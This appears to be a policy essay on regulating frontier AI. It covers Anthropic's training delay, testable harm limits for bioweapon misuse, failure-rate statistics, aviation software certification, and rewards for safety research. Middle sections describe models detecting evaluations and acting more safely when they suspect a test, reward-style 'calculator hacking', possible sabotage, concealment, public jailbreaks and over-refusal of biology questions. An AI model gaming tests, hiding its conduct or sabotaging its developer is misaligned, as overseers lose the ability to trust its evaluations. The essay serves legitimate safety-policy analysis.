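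Reaching the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Its plans for this stage include the moonshot security projects, detailed logs of all critical AI development, systematic checks on its models' behaviour and better internal tests that attack its safeguards. It must also have an outside expert review its risk reports. The policy recommends much more for the whole industry, including security that would probably withstand well-funded state hackers. Anthropic had already said it could not commit to those recommendations unilaterally.

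### The six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. Amodei said the decision did not follow a specific incident. He called six weeks "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

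*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that the company had already transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

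The delay was a sacrifice that Anthropic's policy did not require. It is also evidence against part of a prediction in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which concluded in October that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. But it is hard to attribute the decision to the threshold, because critics had also been pressing Anthropic. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition had declared that it was not a safe AI laboratory.

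A six-week delay, like the government's short holds in June, gives a developer little reason to pay for research. If a model would earn 1,000 a year, the delay costs about 115, so a one-in-five chance of avoiding it is worth only 23.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Investors may have welcomed the delay, but there were also rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so the rise is weak evidence that the market rewards caution.

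### When a promise binds only one company

Anthropic replies to its critics that a company cannot control the overall danger by restraining itself. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. OpenAI's clause about rivals' releases rests on similar reasoning, and Google DeepMind accepts that its security measures are fully effective only if the rest of the industry adopts them.

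The argument is serious. When CFC producers faced limits, the Montreal Protocol protected them from rivals in countries outside the treaty. An AI company that waits has no such protection. But Anthropic loosened its policy before the problem had occurred. The policy says the situation "has not yet arisen", though the company thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Competition also gives a company a stronger reason to have safeguards ready, as long as it would hold back a model without them. Suppose that waiting while rivals go ahead would cost a developer 400 because customers would leave, and that research costing 50 has a one-in-five chance of making the wait unnecessary. If q is the chance that the company would keep its promise to wait, the expected return is 0.2 × q × 400 = 80q, so the research pays only if q is above 62.5 percent. A clause that lets the company go ahead when rivals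 do lowers q when having safeguards ready would be worth most.

Such clauses can also reinforce one another. If one developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, a second may loosen its own requirements, which gives a third a reason to do the same. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead avoids this problem, but the promise will rarely apply if the leading companies are only a few months apart.

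A law that covered every developer would reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting, because rivals would have to wait too. It would also reward invention more, since the first company with an adequate safeguard could sell its model while the others were still working on theirs. Amodei now wants the government to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". He has an interest in restraining competitors as well as his own company, and Hashim judged the draft bill that Anthropic circulated earlier in the autumn to be weak. A law like this would turn the companies' promise into a requirement, but the regulator would still have to decide how much improvement was enough, which none of the three companies has quantified.

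## Whether a harm limit for AI can be measured

A regulator that sets a safety threshold needs a number that somebody can check. Limits on car exhaust were set in grams per mile, and the FAA has proposed a limit on the pressure that supersonic aircraft produce at the ground. A regulator could set a similar limit for AI models, though they raise some problems that engines don't. The limit would have to allow a moderate level of risk, because testing could not confirm a very low one.

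### From risk to something testable

The most direct limit would apply to the risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. For instance, one rule could be that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. British nuclear regulation already treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death from any one plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

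Such a threshold can measure very different dangers in one unit, such as expected deaths. A company has to accept the limit before it sees its results, so it can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Koessler and colleagues think the threshold could also give the company a continuing reason to invent better safeguards, because the company chooses which ones to use.

Estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about attackers. A company that must stay under a limit also has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and to rely on them more as the estimates improve.

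A regulator could measure only part of the risk today. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 people a year seriously try to get a model's help with a biological weapon. The safeguards let 1 in 100 of them succeed, and 1 in 50 of those then carries out an attack. The expected number of attacks is 200 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years. Only intelligence agencies can estimate how many people try and how many would follow through, and they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But testers can measure how often the safeguards fail by acting as attackers. Better safeguards lower this failure rate, so a limit on it would be an outcome threshold rather than a proxy limit.

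### A draft limit

The table sets out what such a rule might contain. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Part of the rule | Draft |
|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | A tester gets detailed, correct help with a key step in making a biological weapon |
| One trial | A skilled tester spends up to 40 hours and $1,000 of computing, with any account or tool an attacker could get |
| Limit | Testers succeed in fewer than 1 in 100 trials, with 95 percent confidence |
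| Harmless requests | The model refuses no more than 1 in 50 ordinary questions from biologists and students |
| Who tests | A laboratory that the regulator chooses and pays for with a fee on all developers |
| Date | Two years after publication, then for every new model and every three months |
| Penalty | The developer can't offer the model until it passes |

The fixed budget matters because almost any safeguard will fail if someone attacks it for long enough. Forty hours represents the effort of a determined individual rather than a government laboratory. The regulator would publish the budget and the pass mark but keep the exact questions secret.

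The easiest way to pass would be to make the model refuse anything that sounds like biology, so the draft also limits refusals. The refusal limit has to apply specifically to biologists' questions. If biology makes up 1 percent of a model's traffic and the model refuses a fifth of it, the overall refusal rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points. A developer could truthfully report that small increase while making the model much less useful to biologists.

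A developer could also remove the dangerous knowledge from the training data, as Moonshot did with cyberattack material. This is like meeting a sulphur limit by burning low-sulphur coal. It makes the model safer, but it may deprive researchers of a useful ability and might produce no technique that anyone else can use. A regulator that cares mainly about safety should accept it. A regulator that also wants to keep the ability could require a minimum score on legitimate biology problems, but that would forbid a safe choice.

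Another easy approach would be to restrict the model to verified customers, so that testers with ordinary accounts never reach it. Attackers can steal or buy a verified account, so some trials should start with one. Models with published weights need a different trial, in which testers may switch off any separate filter or retrain the model, as an attacker with a copy could.

### How many clean trials it takes

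After n independent trials with no failures, a tester can be 95 percent confident that a model's failure rate is below about 3/n. A model that fails in a fraction p of trials has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through all n without failing. That chance is 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The last two columns apply the 3/n rule to 40-hour trials with testers who cost $150 an hour.

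| Limit on the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Hours of testing | Cost of testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 12,000 | $1.8 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 120,000 | $18 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 12 million | $1.8 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 120 billion | $18 trillion |

Testing whether a model meets the draft's limit of 1 in 100 would take six people a year, which a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model can afford. Testing for a limit of 1 in 100,000 would take 6,000 people a year. Computers can run 300,000 automated attacks much more cheaply, but the results would cover only automated attacks, and somebody would still have to judge whether each answer would actually have helped an attacker.

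Anthropic's second filter has had too little testing to show whether it meets the draft limit. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, which is equivalent to about 42 of the draft's trials. That many trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 7 percent. The testers were also looking for a universal jailbreak, which is harder to find than a single forbidden answer. A regulator would need to run a pilot test before it could tell how strict the limit is.

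A test that allows no failures also holds developers to a stricter standard than the limit itself. A model whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit of 1 in 100 has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need a rate of about 1 in 2,800, or 28 times lower than the limit. The regulator can reduce this difference by running more trials and allowing a few failures. With about 1,050 trials and up to five failures allowed, a model would need a rate only about three times lower than the limit to have the same 90 percent chance of passing.

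Retakes make a safety test easier to pass. If a developer can make a trivial change and try again, a model at the harm limit has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. To prevent this, the regulator would have to count earlier failures or charge heavily for each new test.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real attacks. Three hundred testers who all try the same published tricks provide much less evidence than the formula implies.

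### What aviation did with one in a billion

Aviation has a much stricter limit. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) says that each type of catastrophic failure should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains where the figure may have come from. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten possible catastrophic failures apiece, there are 100 possible failures in all. For none of them to be expected in the fleet's lifetime, each can have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour, since ten million hours times 100 failures is one billion.

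By the 3/n rule, confirming that rate would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts. If two separate parts each fail once in 100,000 hours and only the loss of both is catastrophic, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in ten billion. Manufacturers can measure how often each part fails, and physical separation makes it reasonable to multiply the two rates.

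Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* shows why this doesn't work for software. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, so a second copy fails in the same way. Separately written versions can also fail together, although engineers had hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and far more of the failures coincided than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

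AI developers face the same difficulty when they stack safeguards. If two filters each miss 1 dangerous request in 1,000 and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 in a million gets past both. But if both were trained on similar examples, the same disguise may get a request past both, and the combined miss rate could be close to 1 in 1,000.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem either. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach a standard similar to aviation's after 23 fixes. But each remaining fault would be rarer than the one before, and testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last one. A developer that patches jailbreaks one by one could also make rapid progress early on and still be unable to prove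 that it had finished.

Butler and Finelli saw two options, both unappealing. Society could accept a lower standard for software that lives depend on, or stop trying to establish its reliability by experiment. Littlewood, another specialist in the field, likewise concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

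Aviation regulators kept the limit for the aircraft's systems but used a process rule for the software instead. Where exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical, the FAA lets manufacturers rely on "development assurance", a disciplined way of designing and checking. Rushby describes the guideline behind it, DO-178B, which required software whose failure could be catastrophic to meet 66 objectives, such as reviewing the design and tracing every requirement through to the code and its tests. Less critical software had to meet fewer objectives, and none of the 66 was a failure rate.

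When Rushby wrote, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. That was before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which a flight-control program pushed the plane's nose down after a faulty sensor reading. Rushby had already warned that nobody knew exactly how well the guideline worked, or why. Part of the explanation might be that the industry was experienced and cautious, changed its designs slowly, and investigated every accident. Frontier AI developers have little of that experience and change their designs constantly.

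The same retreat would protect the public less well in AI for a further reason. Rushby splits the chance that software fails into the chance that it contains a fault at all and the chance that a faulty program fails in use. Careful development lowers the first chance, so less testing is needed to bound the second. If a regulator accepts that a program has at most a 1 in 10 chance of containing a fault, testing need only show a failure rate of at most 1 in 100 to support a claim of 1 in 1,000. By the 3/n rule, that cuts the number of trials from 3,000 to 300. But no developer can credibly say that its model may have no jailbreak at all, so careful development can't reduce the testing a model needs in this way.

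### Can a test of an AI model predict anything?

Some critics think that running more trials would not be enough. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that a safety test needs a causal theory to connect its result with what happens later. We know from physics that a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 kilometres an hour will also protect them at 30, because the force is smaller. No similar theory connects an AI model's response to one request with its response to the next. Imagine a test for a talking toy in which every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help". The toy could pass by refusing whenever it hears that word, and then explain how to build a bomb to a child who leaves it out.

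This is a strong argument against trusting a fixed list of questions, particularly one that developers can practise on, but it is weaker against random sampling. Pollsters can estimate a vote without a theory of why people vote as they do, as long as their sample resembles the electorate.

OpenAI has since tried something close to that. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had new models continue real conversations from earlier models. They used the results to forecast how often each new model would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst was for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking". They expected it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and found it in 35.2, about 21 times as many.

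So tests can predict something, though Stanovsky and colleagues seem to rule this out when they write that nobody can be certain about these models "to any extent". Overall, the forecasts were not clearly better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. They did better when behaviour changed substantially, which is when a regulator would need them most. The forecasts covered ordinary users of ChatGPT rather than people trying to defeat its safeguards.

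A regulator could allow for errors of this size by setting a stricter pass mark. If forecasts may be five times too low, a model's forecast rate has to be below 1 in 500 for the regulator to be confident that the real rate is below 1 in 100. To cover an error as large as the one for calculator hacking, the forecast rate would have to be below 1 in 2,100.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to avoid the 3/n rule by extrapolating from how risk grows with the number of requests. When it used 900 requests to predict the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Such forecasts are useful as an early warning but less reliable as a pass mark, since a tenfold error could decide whether a developer passes or fails. Butler and Finelli also warned against extrapolating into a range that nobody can test, because a pattern that holds when failures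 are fairly common may not hold when they are rare.

### When a smarter model looks safer

The link between safety scores and general capability that AI Frontiers describes would be a serious flaw in a technology-forcing rule. If a developer's next model scores better simply because it is more capable, the developer can meet the limit without doing any safety research.

The draft limit would be vulnerable to this as models become more capable. A more capable model may detect more disguised requests and so fail less often, but it gives better help when it does fail. Suppose an old model fails in 2 trials out of 100, and each failure takes an attacker a tenth of the way to a weapon. A new model fails in 1 trial out of 100, but that failure takes the attacker eight tenths of the way. The failure rate has halved, while the expected help per 100 attempts has risen from 0.2 to 0.8 of the way to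 a weapon.

The regulator could partly address this by weighting each failure according to how much the answer adds to what the attacker could find elsewhere. It could also test the same model with and without its safeguards, as Anthropic did with its first filter, so that a difference in capability could not explain a lower failure rate with the safeguards.

### Models that recognise a test

AI models can often recognise a test without being programmed to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the emissions test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones, so models released since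 then may do better still.

Recognising a test when asked is different from behaving differently because of it. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) added a single sentence saying that alignment was being tested, which changed how models from 13 developer families judged war. For nine models, civilian victims replaced the chance of success as the most important factor. However, regulators rarely state their purpose so plainly.

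The evidence is more mixed when models have to work out for themselves that they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found that on hazardous tasks DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of runs where it suspected a test and in 39 percent of the others. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. But suspicion did not seem to affect the results systematically. In one run, a model reasoned that the correct response to a test might be to refuse, but decided that it was probably expected to complete the task, and carried on.

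Test results can therefore overstate or understate the danger. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which examined a security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that a model may behave worse in a simulation because it thinks nothing there is real, in which case the results would overstate the danger. If the model instead behaves well because it recognises that its conduct is being tested, the results would understate it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

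A regulator could add a margin for ordinary error. If a model's measured rate is 24 percent and its real rate is 39 percent, multiplying the measured rate by about 1.6 corrects the error. No fixed margin would be enough for a model that deliberately hid what it would do, because its measured rate could be zero.

The draft limit is less vulnerable than most tests to models detecting that they are being tested, since a good tester and a real attacker send much the same messages. The laboratory could also buy ordinary accounts and spread its requests among normal traffic. The researchers who exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating used a similar approach when they rented cars. Williams and colleagues found that models continuing real conversations suspected a test about as often as they did in actual use. The problem is much harder for a limit on what a model might do of its own accord, such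 as sabotaging its developer's work, because testers would have to fake a situation in which sabotage was possible.

### Attackers who learn

People look for ways around an AI safeguard and share what they find, whereas the nitrogen oxides in car exhaust do not adapt to a catalytic converter. A failure rate of 1 in 100 may be accurate on the day of the test and far too low a week later if somebody has published a jailbreak that works every time. Anthropic's first filter lasted less than a week under public attack.

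In the earlier example, 200 people a year seriously tried to misuse the model, and at the draft limit two of them succeeded. Suppose that one working jailbreak becomes public each year and the developer takes ten days to block it. About five or six of the 200 people would try during those ten days, and all of them could succeed. The developer's response time would then matter more than the success rate the regulator tested.

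The draft should therefore include a second number, such as a 24-hour limit for blocking a jailbreak after someone reports it. That would cut the expected number of successes during the gap from between 5 and 6 to about 0.5. It would also give developers a reason to invent faster ways to find and repair weaknesses. It would not affect copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

### Does demand for a measure produce one?

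Supporters of outcome thresholds can reply that people often develop good instruments after the need for them arises, as happened with portable emissions equipment. On this view, a perfect test of AI will never arrive if governments wait for it before setting a limit, but announcing a limit will soon lead laboratories to compete to measure it.

Aviation is an awkward example for that view. Its regulators had a numerical limit, wealthy manufacturers and strong reasons to want a test, but they still had to accept process rules for software. Better equipment could measure exhaust on the road, but it can't reduce the number of failure-free trials needed to establish a rate of one in a billion. Demand will probably produce cheaper testers, better ways of judging answers and tests that are harder to distinguish from real use. These would help a great deal with limits between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.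 According to Rushby, nuclear regulators typically test protective software to about 1 in 1,000, so a limit in that range would not be unusual for a dangerous technology.

Whether 1 in 1,000 is safe enough depends on the harm. It may be adequate for a danger that requires skill, money and several further steps after the model has helped. It would be far too weak for a model that could cause a catastrophe by itself and had millions of opportunities a day. In that case, a regulator would need another basis for confidence, such as limits on what the model can access.

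### Paying for safety research first

In AI Frontiers, the law professor Yonathan Arbel argues that too little is known yet to write good standards. Arbel proposes "catalytic regulation", in which the government would first reward safety research, and the results would make later mandates more effective. Arbel also thinks rewards have a better chance of being adopted than mandates in the current American political climate.

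The plan would give developers a tax credit for safety research, and customers one for using AI systems with a safety certificate. The government would favour companies with good safety records when buying AI or granting clearances, and patent rules would let inventors of safety techniques license them at modest rates. Companies would also compete for prestige through a presidential medal and a public ranking.

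Arbel models the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded companies for working on rare diseases. Regulators approved hundreds of drugs for these diseases in the following decades. Large drug companies already had the money, and the Act's credit changed where they spent it. Arbel thinks AI companies need the same incentive, and reports that OpenAI promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured but provided 1 to 2 percent.

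In the earlier calculation, a tax credit would lower R, the cost of research, without raising the return. When enforcement was doubtful, research that cost 100 had an expected return of 80, so it wasn't worth doing. A 25 percent credit would cut the cost to 75 and make it worthwhile. But a developer that faces only a process rule would still pay 10 for no extra return, even with a 90 percent credit. The credit would work best alongside a threshold, or for companies that already had some commercial reason to do the research.

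The main objection, which Arbel acknowledges, is that officials may not be able to tell safety research from ordinary capabilities research. Arbel relies on audits, and argues that companies have little reason to cheat because they already spend so much on capabilities. But Arbel underestimates the simplest form of abuse, in which a company relabels work it was going to do anyway and collects the credit without redirecting any money. The comparison with orphan drugs also leaves out a large difference, since regulators had clinical trials to show whether a drug worked, and a company could not sell one that failed.

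The other rewards depend even more on the missing measure. Arbel suggests certifying AI systems against common-sense requirements at first and updating those requirements once or twice a year. But the certificate is supposed to cover properties such as resistance to deception, which nobody yet knows how to test reliably. If safety scores track capability, the most capable model could top a public ranking and gain the prestige, which Arbel says is hard to fake.

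The evidence that prestige works is also weak. Arbel cites a federal programme that gives workplaces a flag for meeting safety standards. Its members have injury rates about 50 percent below their industry's average, but safe workplaces are the most likely to apply, so the gap doesn't show how much the flag improved safety.

A prize could avoid some of these problems by paying only for results. If the government offered 600 for a safeguard that met the draft limit, research that cost 100 and succeeded one time in five would have an expected return of 120, provided no rival won first. The government would still need the test, but it could try it out without taking anyone's product off the market. However, developers that didn't enter could keep selling models with weaker safeguards, and Arbel concedes that rewards alone may not bring every company up to a high standard.
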